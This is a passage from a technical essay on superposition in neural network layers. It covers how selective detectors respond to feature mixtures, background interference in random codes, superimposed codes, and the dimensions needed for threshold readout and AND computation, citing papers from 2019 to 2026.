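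Both ties follow from a property of spherical designs, which Delsarte, Goethals and Seidel studied in 1977. A spherical t-design is a set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial of degree t or less has the same average as over the whole sphere. For a fixed push v, (x·v)⁴ is a polynomial of degree 4 in x, and its average over the whole sphere doesn't depend on the direction of v because a sphere looks the same from every direction. If the features and their opposites form a 4-design, the average over the features doesn't depend on the direction of v either. The corners of a regular hexagon, which are the triangle's three directions and their opposites, form a 5-design, and so do the corners of an icosahedron. A code that reaches the rank-trace floor when we read each feature along its own direction ties at p = 2 for the same reason.

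When p is between 2 and 4, the features lose their advantage, and no direction scores lower than they do. This follows from results about a code's energy, the average of |x·y|^p over all pairs of its directions, including each direction paired with itself. *Optimal measures for p-frame energies on spheres* (2019) proves that the six diagonals of the icosahedron have the lowest possible energy for every p from 2 to 4. The general theorem, which *Energy on spheres and discreteness of minimizing measures* (2019) restates, also covers the triangle. If some direction scored lower than the features of such a code, shifting a little of the code's weight to that direction would lower the energy, which is impossible because the energy is already at its minimum.

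Low energy means low interference on average, so spreading features as evenly as possible can reduce selectivity. It can also produce a useless code. For 12 features in three dimensions, one lowest-energy arrangement puts two features on each of the six diagonals, and no later layer could distinguish two features that share a diagonal.

However, exact cancellation at p = 4 requires at least d(d + 1)/2 features in d dimensions, by the 1977 bound on the size of designs. That is 3 features in a plane, 6 in three dimensions and about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions. In codes with fewer features, evenness does little harm to selectivity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its results with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where every overlap is 1/7 or −1/7. At p = 3, a feature of this code scores 1.14 and an average direction about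 0.62, and tilting away from a feature in any direction lowers the score.

### Responses that ignore negative readings

In the triangle, f₁ + f₂ equals −f₃. The response model uses absolute values, so it gives this mixture the same score as the third feature. A one-sided response, which sets negative readings to zero before raising them to a power, avoids this. At p = 2, a push of length 1 scores 1 along f₁, 0.75 along the mixture 30 degrees away, and 0.5 along the even mixture of f₁ and f₂, so the network responds more strongly to single features than to these mixtures. This doesn't contradict the argument against quadratic responses, because squaring only the positive readings does not give a quadratic form.

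A ReLU doesn't help if the opposite directions also represent features. With six features at the corners of a hexagon, every push has a positive reading along one member of each opposite pair, unless it is perpendicular to both. The one-sided score is therefore the same as the two-sided score of the triangle, including the tie at p = 4. The same is true of 12 features at the corners of an icosahedron. Small trained networks often store features in opposite pairs, so we can't assume that a ReLU solves the problem.

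### The background in a random code

Large layers are more likely to resemble random codes than icosahedra. If the F feature directions are random, a push of length 1 in d dimensions has a reading of typical size 1/√d along each unrelated feature. These readings follow a bell curve, and their p-th powers add up to about

B = F × m_p / d^(p/2)

where m_p is the average of |z|^p for a standard normal variable z. It is 1 at p = 2, about 1.6 at p = 3 and 3 at p = 4. B is a background that every push produces, whatever its direction. The last two columns are for 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

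| Push of length 1 | Score | At p = 3 | At p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1 + B | 6.05 | 1.30 |
| Even mixture of two features | 2^(1 − p/2) + B | 5.75 | 0.80 |
| Random direction | B | 5.05 | 0.30 |

A feature scores more than four times as much as a random direction at p = 4, but only 20 percent more at p = 3. The contrast fades once B is well above 1, which happens when there are more than roughly d^(p/2) features. In 4,096 dimensions, B reaches 1 at about 13,000 features for p = 2.3, 160,000 for p = 3 and 5.6 million for p = 4. Half of the unrelated readings are negative, so a one-sided response halves the background, but this only doubles the number of features the layer can hold at the same contrast.

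### How the background lowers the measured exponent

An experimenter who leaves out the background will underestimate the exponent. Suppose p is 3 and B is 1. A feature then scores 2 and an even mixture of two features scores 1.71, so a push along the mixture must be 5.4 percent longer to have the same effect. An experimenter who assumed there was no background would infer from that difference an exponent of 2.36 instead of 3. The table shows the exponent they would infer in other cases.

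| Underlying p | B = 0.3 | B = 1 | B = 3 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.65 | 2.36 | 2.16 | 2.05 |
| 4 | 3.08 | 2.52 | 2.21 | 2.07 |
| 6 | 3.41 | 2.58 | 2.22 | 2.07 |

With a background of 3 or more, the measured value is almost useless for estimating the underlying exponent. The typical result in language models, 2.3, could come from p = 3 with a background of 1.3 or from p = 6 with a background of 2.2. Two random directions would give an exponent of 2 in either case, as the controls did.

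The good fit of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's curves can't confirm that the other features contribute little, although they take it as confirmation. For p = 3 and B = 1, the boundary of the plateau stays within 0.3 percent of the curve for p = 2.36 without a background. That difference is well below the 1.2 percent fitting error for wealth and gender.

Like imperfect candidate directions, the background is a reason to think that the measured exponents are lower bounds. But a higher underlying exponent would not make the network better at suppressing mixtures. If p is 6 and B is 2.2, the network still responds to an even mixture almost as readily as to a feature, because most of the response comes from the background.

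Comparing features with random directions could separate the two quantities. With p = 3 and B = 1.3, a random push has to be about 21 percent longer than a push along a feature, but with p = 6 and B = 2.2, it has to be only 6 percent longer. For the toy denoising network with 8,192 features, an exponent of about 3.9 and a background of 0.35 reproduce the measured extra lengths of 12 percent for an even mixture and 41 percent for a random direction. Fitting the mixture alone would give an exponent of 3. The two-ratio fit doesn't test the model, since two free numbers can always match two ratios. The fitted background is about ten times higher than a random code of that size would produce, probably because the features share neurons.

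### When the peaks themselves disappear

Features can remain local peaks even when the background is much higher than their own contribution. If the background were perfectly level, it would raise all scores equally and leave the peaks in place. In fact it slopes a little, which moves each peak away from its feature. A rough estimate of this shift, in radians, is

√(c × F / d^(p − 1))

where c is the average of |z|^(2p − 2), which is 3 at p = 3 and 15 at p = 4. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the shift is about 2 degrees at p = 4 and 31 degrees at p = 3. The peaks stop marking the features when the shift approaches one radian, at roughly d^(p − 1) features. In 4,096 dimensions, that is about 40,000 features for p = 2.3, 6 million for p = 3 and 5 billion for p = 4.

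Theorems about tensors support both estimates at p = 4. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and a matrix is a tensor with two. The score at p = 4 comes from applying a four-index tensor, built from the features, to four copies of the push. In the scale used here, the average score over all directions is 3F/d², which is B. Ge and Ma's theorem on random features shows that every peak clearly above this level lies within about √(F/d³) of a feature or its opposite, ignoring logarithmic factors. This distance depends on F and d in the same way as the rough estimate. The theorem covers only up to about d² features, so it doesn't confirm that peaks survive up to d³.

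Finding the peaks is a separate problem. Ge and Ma prove that a search that keeps moving uphill will find a feature if it starts slightly above the average score, and they conjecture that a random start is enough. Wein (2022), in *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials*, considers larger numbers of features. A random tensor with k indices uniquely determines its components when there are up to about d^(k − 1) of them. But for k = 3 and k = 4, the most studied cases, the known fast algorithms recover the components only when there are up to about d^(k/2).

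Wein made one component slightly larger than the others and asked whether an algorithm could find it. He proved that low-degree polynomials in the tensor's entries, which include many standard methods, succeed when the number of components is below d^(k/2) and fail when it is above. These are the same two powers as for the contrast and the peaks. A response could therefore contain enough information to identify every feature even though no known fast method would find them. If a search for sensitive directions failed, that would not show that the network lacks privileged directions.

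### Codes made of small sets of neurons

A designer can choose codewords deliberately, rather than at random, so that a few active features together are never mistaken for another feature. Kautz and Singleton constructed such sets in 1964 and called them superimposed codes. Each codeword marks a small set of positions. In a code of strength k, no combination of k codewords marks all the positions of another codeword.

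One construction uses polynomials and 49 neurons, each labeled by a pair (x, y), where x and y run from 0 to 6. Each feature has its own quadratic a + bx + cx², computed modulo 7, and its codeword consists of the seven neurons (x, y) where y is the quadratic's value at x. There are 7³ = 343 choices of a, b and c, so the 49 neurons hold 343 codewords of seven neurons each.

Two different quadratics agree for at most two values of x, because their difference has at most two roots. For example, x² and x agree only at 0 and 1. Any two codewords therefore share at most two neurons, so three codewords cover at most six of a fourth codeword's seven neurons. A laboratory could use the same code to identify up to three infected samples among 343 with 49 pooled tests. Each sample would go into seven pools, and every healthy sample would be in at least one pool that tests negative.

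The construction works for any prime number. With 61 in place of 7, it gives 226,981 codewords on 3,721 neurons, and up to 30 features can be active at once. Straight lines modulo 11, evaluated at five points, give 121 codewords on 55 neurons. Each codeword uses five neurons, and any two share at most one. This is close to the size of the L4 network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained, which has 100 features and 50 neurons. Designed codes for that network also needed small overlaps to work nearly as well as the learned code.

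The guarantee assumes that features are either absent or fully present. If the neurons only add up their inputs, a feature at strength 3.5 contributes 3.5 × 2/7 = 1 to the reading of another feature that shares two of its neurons, so the other feature falsely appears to be present. Neurons that cap their output, like those in the networks trained to discard the strength of tokens, prevent this error.

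Codewords with only positive entries also share a common direction. A push of length 1 spread equally across all 49 neurons gives each of the 343 features a reading of 0.38. The response model sums the pth powers of these readings. At p = 4, the common direction scores 7.0 and a single feature only 1.87, while at p = 6 the feature scores slightly higher. Detectors with a threshold of 0.9 fire after a push of length 0.9 along a feature, but only after a push of length 2.4 along the common direction. Thresholds can therefore make a network selective even when a sum of fourth powers would make it look unselective.

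In the L4 network, the small negative weights outside each codeword make features align less with the common direction. A feature with weights of 0.34 on six neurons and −0.02 on the other 44 has a cosine of 0.19 with that direction, compared with 0.35 if the outside weights were zero.

### Which thresholds recover every combination

Ivanitskiy and colleagues asked when a single layer of thresholds can recover exactly which features are active. They used the 2022 toy model with features that are either 0 or 1. The network succeeds if its outputs are positive for the active features and no others. A bias of −0.7 acts as a threshold of 0.7.

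For directions of length 1, they give an exact condition for recovering every combination of up to k features. An absent feature gets its highest reading when the active features are those with the largest positive overlaps. A present feature gets its lowest reading when the other k − 1 active features have the most negative overlaps. A threshold exists if, for each feature,

(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the sizes of the k − 1 most negative overlaps) < 1

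We can check this condition for a given code by sorting its overlaps. By contrast, the corresponding condition in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, is hard to verify.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues apply the condition to equiangular tight frames, codes in which all overlaps have the same size, as small as F features in d dimensions allow. If such a code has more than d + 1 features, the largest k is half of √(d(F − 1)/(F − d)), with rounding. For many more features than dimensions, this is about √d/2. The factor of a half arises because positive overlaps raise the readings of absent features while negative overlaps lower those of present ones. They prove that nearly every feature has a fairly balanced mix of positive and negative overlaps. Codes without positive overlaps, such as the triangle, avoid the positive part of the condition, but they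 can contain at most 2d directions.

The condition covers the worst case. For the code with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, it guarantees recovery of any three active features, but the paper's illustration shows a particular set of six being recovered correctly.

For random Gaussian codes with F features in d dimensions, the guaranteed number of active features grows in proportion to √(d/log F). The bounds are loose. For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, they place a related number, which is at most about twice the true limit, between 6 and 215 with a probability of at least 90 percent.

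### Thresholds that also ignore mixtures

Recovering active features does not require selectivity. In the triangle, a threshold of zero recovers any one or two features, but the detectors then respond to arbitrarily small pushes in any direction. To ignore an even mixture of two features, scaled to length 1, the threshold must be at least the mixture's reading along each feature, √((1 + c)/2), where c is the overlap between the two features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues don't consider mixtures, but we can combine this requirement with their condition.

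| Code | Features | Dimensions | Largest k | Thresholds that work at this k | Highest reading from an even mixture | Largest k if detectors ignore mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Equal overlaps of ±1/7 | 50 | 25 | 3 | 0.43 to 0.71 | 0.76 | 2 |
| Quadratics modulo 7 | 343 | 49 | 3 | 0.86 to 1 | 0.80 | 3 |
| The same code minus its average | 343 | 42 | 3 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.76 | 2 |

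The conflict is clearest in the triangle, where two features at full strength produce the same arrow as their even mixture of length 1.

Negative overlaps between directions generally undermine selectivity. They lower the readings of features that are present, so the threshold has to be low, which lets mixtures through. The quadratic code has only positive overlaps, which raise the readings of absent features. Its threshold therefore has to be high enough that it rejects even mixtures of two features, but it also misses a lone feature present at strength 0.8. Subtracting the average codeword removes the common direction and uses seven fewer dimensions, but it introduces negative overlaps of −1/6 and reduces the number of features that can be active.

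Larger layers can still meet both requirements, with a moderate loss of capacity. If no two directions in a 4,096-dimensional code overlap by more than 1/64, the condition guarantees recovery of any 32 active features. If the detectors must also ignore equal mixtures of two features, the guarantee falls to 19 active features.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also consider features that become active independently at random, and require only that recovery succeed with high probability. For evenly spread codes with low overlaps, the average number of active features can then be as high as order d/log F, instead of √d. Their proof uses a threshold of about 1/2, halfway between the ideal readings of 0 and 1. An even mixture of two perpendicular features gives each a reading of 0.71, which is above the threshold, so these detectors are not selective.

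A second part of the same theorem bounds the error of every reading, so we can raise the threshold to about 0.71. Interference may then lower the reading of a present feature by at most 0.29 instead of 0.5. The allowed number of active features is roughly proportional to the square of this margin, so it falls to about a third. For example, the number falls from about 385 to 120 with 65,536 dimensions, about a million features, no overlap above 1/256 and a failure rate of 1 percent. With 4,096 dimensions, 65,536 features and no overlap above 1/64, the theorem guarantees only about 21 active features even without selectivity, fewer than the 32 that the worst-case condition allows. These bounds therefore show an advantage for random activity only in very wide layers, although the true limits may be higher.

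## How many dimensions reliable reading takes, 2026

The recovery condition of Ivanitskiy and colleagues gives the number of features that can be active for a given code. The reverse question is how many dimensions d a layer needs for thresholds to pick out the active features, if it holds F features and k of them are active at once. The answers from 2026 range from about k log F to about k² log F, depending mainly on whether the layer must handle every set of k active features or only a typical one. Logarithms here are natural, and F stands for what these papers call m.

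### Storing features and reading them

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means activations are sums of scaled feature directions. Linear accessibility means each feature also has a probe vector, whose inner product with the activation gives the feature's strength to within an error ε. This error bound must hold for every combination of up to k active features with strengths between −1 and 1.

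A classical result from compressed sensing is that about k log(F/k) dimensions, up to a constant factor, are enough to represent F features linearly if at most k are active at once and any decoder may read them. Linear accessibility, which requires that a linear decoder can read the features, takes far more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k² log F are enough, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) × log(F/k) are necessary.

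The first of these two proofs uses a random code. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features can shift a reading by at most ε. For a million features, ten of them active, and ε = 0.5, no overlap may exceed 0.05, and the proof guarantees such a code at about 22,000 dimensions. This width grows much faster with the number of active features than with the total number. A billion features with ten active would need about 33,000 dimensions, while a million with 20 active would need about 88,000.

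A feature's probe vector does not have to point along its feature direction. Suppose the directions for "cat" and "happy" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), so their overlap is 0.8. The probes (1, −1.33) and (0, 1.67) still read both features exactly, because each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Garg and colleagues construct codes in which all feature directions are nearly parallel and each is nearly perpendicular to its own probe, but this requires long vectors. If all directions and probes have lengths close to 1 and ε is small, each probe must nearly coincide with its feature direction, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

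In the example, a push of length 1 along the direction for "cat" raises the cat reading by 1, while an equal push along the cat probe raises it by 1.67. The direction a network responds to most can therefore differ from the direction along which it writes the feature, which matters for experiments that look for sensitive directions.

### How active features imitate an absent one

Like the rank-trace floor, the lower bound holds because the matrix of readings has rank at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that if d is too small, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one disturbs the other's reading by more than ε/k. Garg and colleagues apply this to every group of F/(4k + 1) features. A theorem about graphs then implies that there are enough of these pairs for at least 2k features to disturb the same probe. At least k of them push its reading in the same direction.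 If k of these are the only active features, their effects add up to an error of more than ε.

For Boolean features, a bias and an activation function such as the ReLU do not change this limit. They never reverse the order of two readings, so if a neuron's output separates inputs with a feature from inputs without it, a threshold on the raw reading separates them too.

We can estimate the effect for a random code with a million features in 4,096 dimensions. Two features typically overlap by 1/64, or about 0.016, but the 15 features best aligned with a given absent feature overlap with it by about 0.07 each. If all 15 are active, the absent feature gets a reading of about 1.03, as if it were present. Fifteen features picked at random would typically give it a reading of about 0.06, positive or negative.

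The sum of the 15 directions has a length of about 4, so scaled to length 1 it gives the absent feature a reading of only 0.26. A detector with a threshold of 0.8 does not fire on this scaled mixture, but it fires falsely when all 15 features are present at full strength, because the reading is then about four times as large. A detector that is selective among vectors of equal length can therefore still fail from interference when many features are active.

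### Typical sets of active features

Inputs rarely contain exactly the features that would imitate another one. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers a set of k active features chosen without reference to a random code. Without other noise, every reading is then within ε of the correct value with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) × log(2F/δ)

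For ten active features out of a million, ε = 0.5 and a failure rate of 1 percent, this gives about 1,500 dimensions instead of 22,000. The requirement now grows in proportion to k, because interference terms with random signs partly cancel. The guarantee doesn't cover all sets of active features at once, so up to 1 percent of the possible sets, averaged over random codes, may fail.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (also titled *The Ball and the Box*), calculate the exact constants for a simple model. Each of the d entries of a feature direction is drawn independently from a bell curve with variance 1/d, so the direction has a length of about 1. A random set of k features is active, each with strength 1. An inactive feature overlaps with each active one by about 1/√d, with random signs, so its reading is typically about √(k/d) in size.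 The readings of active features scatter around 1 by nearly the same amount.

To identify all active features, a common threshold must lie above the highest reading of an absent feature and below the lowest reading of an active one. The largest of n independent numbers from a bell curve is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. The highest of the F − k absent readings is therefore about √(k/d) × √(2 log(F − k)), and the lowest of the k active ones is about 1 − √(k/d) × √(2 log k). A gap remains between them if d exceeds

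k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log(F − k)))²

For large k and F, this is a sharp threshold. A slightly wider layer almost always succeeds, and a slightly narrower one almost always fails. We call this threshold the critical width, to avoid confusion with the detectors' thresholds.

If F = k⁴, the second square root is twice the first, so their sum is 3√(2 log k) and the critical width is 18k log k. For 100 active features out of 100 million, this is about 8,300 dimensions. The square-root formula overstates the extremes of moderately sized samples, and the more accurate finite-size values that Li and colleagues use give about 6,300. With the same correction, the layer with a million features and 4,096 dimensions is at the critical width when about 83 random features are active, although 15 chosen ones can already imitate another feature.

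Unlike random codes, learned codes depend on which features occur together. Training could keep a mixture of features that often occur together from being mistaken for a third feature, which would make real inputs easier to read than random sets. It can also give related features overlapping directions, as Prieto and colleagues found for "Christmas" and "December". An adversary who knows the code can search for sets of features on which it fails.

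### The width needed to ignore mixtures

Li and colleagues do not consider mixtures, but their formula can be used to work out how much width selectivity requires. At the critical width, only one threshold works, and it divides the distance between 0 and 1 in proportion to the two square roots. For F = k⁴ this threshold is 2/3. An even mixture of length 1 gives 0.71 along each of its two features, which is above the threshold, so both detectors fire if the mixture appears alone.

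If the threshold is raised to 0.71, interference may lower an active feature's reading by only 0.29 instead of 0.33. The required width therefore rises by 30 percent, from 18k log k to about 23k log k. If F = k², the best threshold is only 0.59, and selectivity doubles the required width. Once F exceeds about k^5.8, or roughly 700,000 features when ten are active, selectivity requires no extra width, because the many absent features already force the threshold above 0.71.

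When other features are active, their interference also shifts the readings of the mixture, so a threshold of exactly 0.71 would block some mixtures and let others through. Ignoring mixtures reliably despite this interference takes a higher threshold and more dimensions.

### Computing ANDs from noisy readings

Li and colleagues also ask how wide a layer must be if the next layer computes the AND of every pair of features. Each pair has its own threshold unit, which adds the readings of its two features. Their calculation counts only the dimensions of the vector that these units read, whereas the universal-AND construction of Hänni and colleagues saves neurons.

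Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two features are active, and only a sum of 2 should make the unit fire. The most dangerous false pair combines the highest reading of an active feature with the highest reading of an absent one. The weakest true pair consists of the two active features with the lowest readings. A common threshold can separate the two cases if d exceeds

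k(3√(2 log k) + √(2 log(F − k)))²

For F = k⁴, computing the AND directly from the readings takes 50k log k dimensions, almost three times the width for recovering the features. A network that first recovers each feature with a threshold and then computes the AND from the clean values needs only 18k log k dimensions, but it requires an additional layer with a unit for each feature. The direct design needs more width because two errors add up before any threshold can remove them.

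The number of dimensions required also depends on the threshold, and rises to 72k log k at 3/2, halfway between 1 and 2. The best threshold is higher than 3/2 because false pairs can contain an absent feature, and there are many more absent features than active ones, which makes the highest reading among false pairs more extreme. In a simulation with 1,024 active features, F = k⁴ and about 369,000 dimensions, all outputs were correct in only 2 of 4,096 random draws with a threshold of 3/2, compared with 3,984 with a threshold of about 1.60.

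The same reasoning applies to other functions, such as OR. An OR must reject pairs in which both features are absent, so the highest readings of absent features enter the calculation twice. For F = k⁴, its critical width is 98k log k, about twice that of an AND.

If an adversary chooses the active features, the width needed for ANDs grows with k² here too. The adversary can take a pair with one active feature and add the k − 1 features that align best with the sum of the pair's two directions. Their interference grows in proportion to k instead of √k, and it can raise the pair's summed reading from 1 to above 3/2. Li and colleagues prove that a threshold of 3/2 then requires on the order of k² log F dimensions, compared with k log F for random sets, when F grows faster than any fixed power of k.

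### Expected errors and reliability

So far, success has meant that all outputs are correct at once with probability close to 1. Li and colleagues call this reliability and compare it with a stricter criterion, under which the expected number of wrong outputs must approach zero. The stricter criterion implies reliability, but not the reverse. Suppose a million outputs all fail together on one input in a thousand. The expected number of errors is 1,000 per input, even though all outputs are correct on 99.9 percent of inputs.

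ANDs fail together because they share readings. If an active feature has an unusually high reading, every AND that pairs it with an absent feature is more likely to fail. There are k(F − k) pairs of an active and an absent feature, but their sums come from only F readings. This sharing doesn't affect the expected number of errors, which depends only on each pair's own chance of failure.

We can plot the two errors of each pair as a point, with the active feature's error on one axis and the absent feature's on the other. If all pairs had independent errors, the points would fill a disc. Because the pairs share readings, the points fill a rectangle whose sides are set by the extremes of the two groups. The disc extends further than the rectangle in the direction that raises the sum of both readings, so avoiding errors there requires more dimensions. With more than two inputs, the disc becomes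 a ball and the rectangle a box, which gave the paper its other title.

| Requirement | Threshold of each unit | Width for F = k⁴, in units of k log k | Width for extremely large F, in units of k log F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected errors approach zero | 3/2 | 80 | 16 |
| All outputs correct | 3/2 | 72 | 8 |
| Expected errors approach zero | Best | 53 | 4 |
| All outputs correct | Best | 50 | 2 |

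The constants in the last column apply only when F grows faster than any fixed power of k, and the formulas approach them slowly. For F = k⁴, the 50k log k in the last row equals 12.5k log F, six times the limiting value. For F = k⁶⁴, the constant is still 3.8 instead of 2. Using the limiting constants to choose the width of a realistic layer would make it much too narrow.

The most extreme simulation used 1,024 active features, F = k⁶⁴, a threshold of 3/2 and 1.5 times the critical width for reliability. No computer could store such a code, so the researchers sampled only the few extreme readings that decide the outcome, and calculated the expected number of errors by numerical integration. All outputs were correct in all 4,096 draws, but the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. There are about 10¹⁹⁵ pairs with one active feature, so a draw far too rare to appear in the sample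 can still dominate the average.

With F = k⁴, the expected number of errors falls below one at about 1.23 times the critical width for reliability, a modest gap. For recovering single features, the two criteria give the same critical width, since each output has its own reading. Both criteria require essentially every output to be correct. A network whose later layers correct occasional mistakes could work with fewer dimensions, and neither critical width describes that case.

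### Beyond random codes and Boolean features

These constants are for Gaussian codes, a single layer of thresholds, and features that are either absent or fully present. Weak features need many more dimensions. A threshold can separate a feature of strength x from an absent one only if the reading errors ε stay below about x/2, and in Vompa's bound the number of dimensions grows as 1/ε². Detecting features at strength 0.2 therefore takes 25 times as many dimensions as at strength 1.

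Part of the analysis also holds for random codes with independent entries from many other distributions, including fairly sparse ones. Each AND has nearly the same chance of failure at a threshold of 3/2, so similar widths keep the expected number of errors low. Li and colleagues leave open whether the critical widths for reliability also apply to these codes, whether learned codes behave similarly, and whether giving each pair its own weights could reduce the width needed for reliability.

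A second layer creates a different problem, because the results have to go back into shared dimensions. With 100 active features out of a million, 4,950 pairs are active. By the formulas, computing all the ANDs takes about 21,000 dimensions, but writing them into a new random code and reading each of them again with few expected errors takes about 650,000. A deep network can avoid needing so many dimensions by passing on only a small selection of results. Hänni and colleagues build this into their theory by assuming that at most k values are 1 at every stage.

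A nonlinear code could use far fewer dimensions. Number the features from 1 to F and form the polynomial

P(y) = the product of (y − s)² over all active features s

The polynomial P(y) is 0 if feature y is active and at least 1 if it is not, so P(i) + P(j) is 0 only if both i and j are active. A layer that stores the polynomial's 2k coefficients can therefore compute every AND with a weighted sum and a threshold. This means the factor of log F in the earlier results comes from using a random linear code, not from computing ANDs. But P's values vary so widely that tiny errors in the coefficients would make the code useless. If features 1, 2 and 3 are active out of 1,000, for example, P(4) is 36 and P(1000) is about 10¹⁸.

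### Decoders that use more computation

A threshold unit reads the activation once, whereas compressed-sensing decoders can use their estimate of one feature to improve the reading of another. Suppose feature 1 is active at strength 3 and feature 2 at strength 1, while an absent feature 3 has an overlap of 0.5 with feature 1 and none with feature 2. The readings are 3, 1 and 1.5, so no common threshold can detect feature 2 without also detecting feature 3. Orthogonal matching pursuit starts with the largest reading, subtracts that feature's contribution and reads the remainder. The readings are then 0, 1 and 0, which correctly identifies feature 2.

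Other decoders estimate all features together. ℓ1 minimisation finds the feature strengths that reproduce the activation exactly with the smallest sum of absolute values. With a suitable code, it recovers every combination of up to k features from on the order of k log(F/k) dimensions, so it avoids the k² scaling of single-step reading even for chosen sets. The Lasso, a related method, allows some reconstruction error.

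For typical sets, Li and colleagues quote about 2k log(F − k) dimensions for the Lasso and 2k log(F/k) for noiseless ℓ1 minimisation with nonnegative strengths. If F = k⁴, these are 8k log k and 6k log k, compared with 18k log k for a layer of thresholds. If F grows faster than any fixed power of k, all three approach 2k log F, so extra computation barely reduces the width needed for typical inputs. Shi and colleagues point out that bounds that seem to conflict are often based on different decoders, distributions of feature strengths or permitted errors.

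The best decoder also depends on the strengths of the active features. According to Vompa, activations in language models contain a few strong features and many progressively weaker ones, which favours a decoder that removes the strongest first. In image models the strengths are more even, and the choice of decoder matters less.

Standard sparse autoencoders estimate all feature strengths in a single step, so they have roughly the same limits as a layer of thresholds. Vompa proposes a version that repeatedly compares its reconstruction with the activation and corrects its estimates. Vompa also cites a proof that transformers, which have many layers, can in principle implement such iterative decoders, but we don't know whether trained language models do. If they do, they could use features that a standard sparse autoencoder cannot recover, and experiments that take candidate directions from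 one would miss those features.
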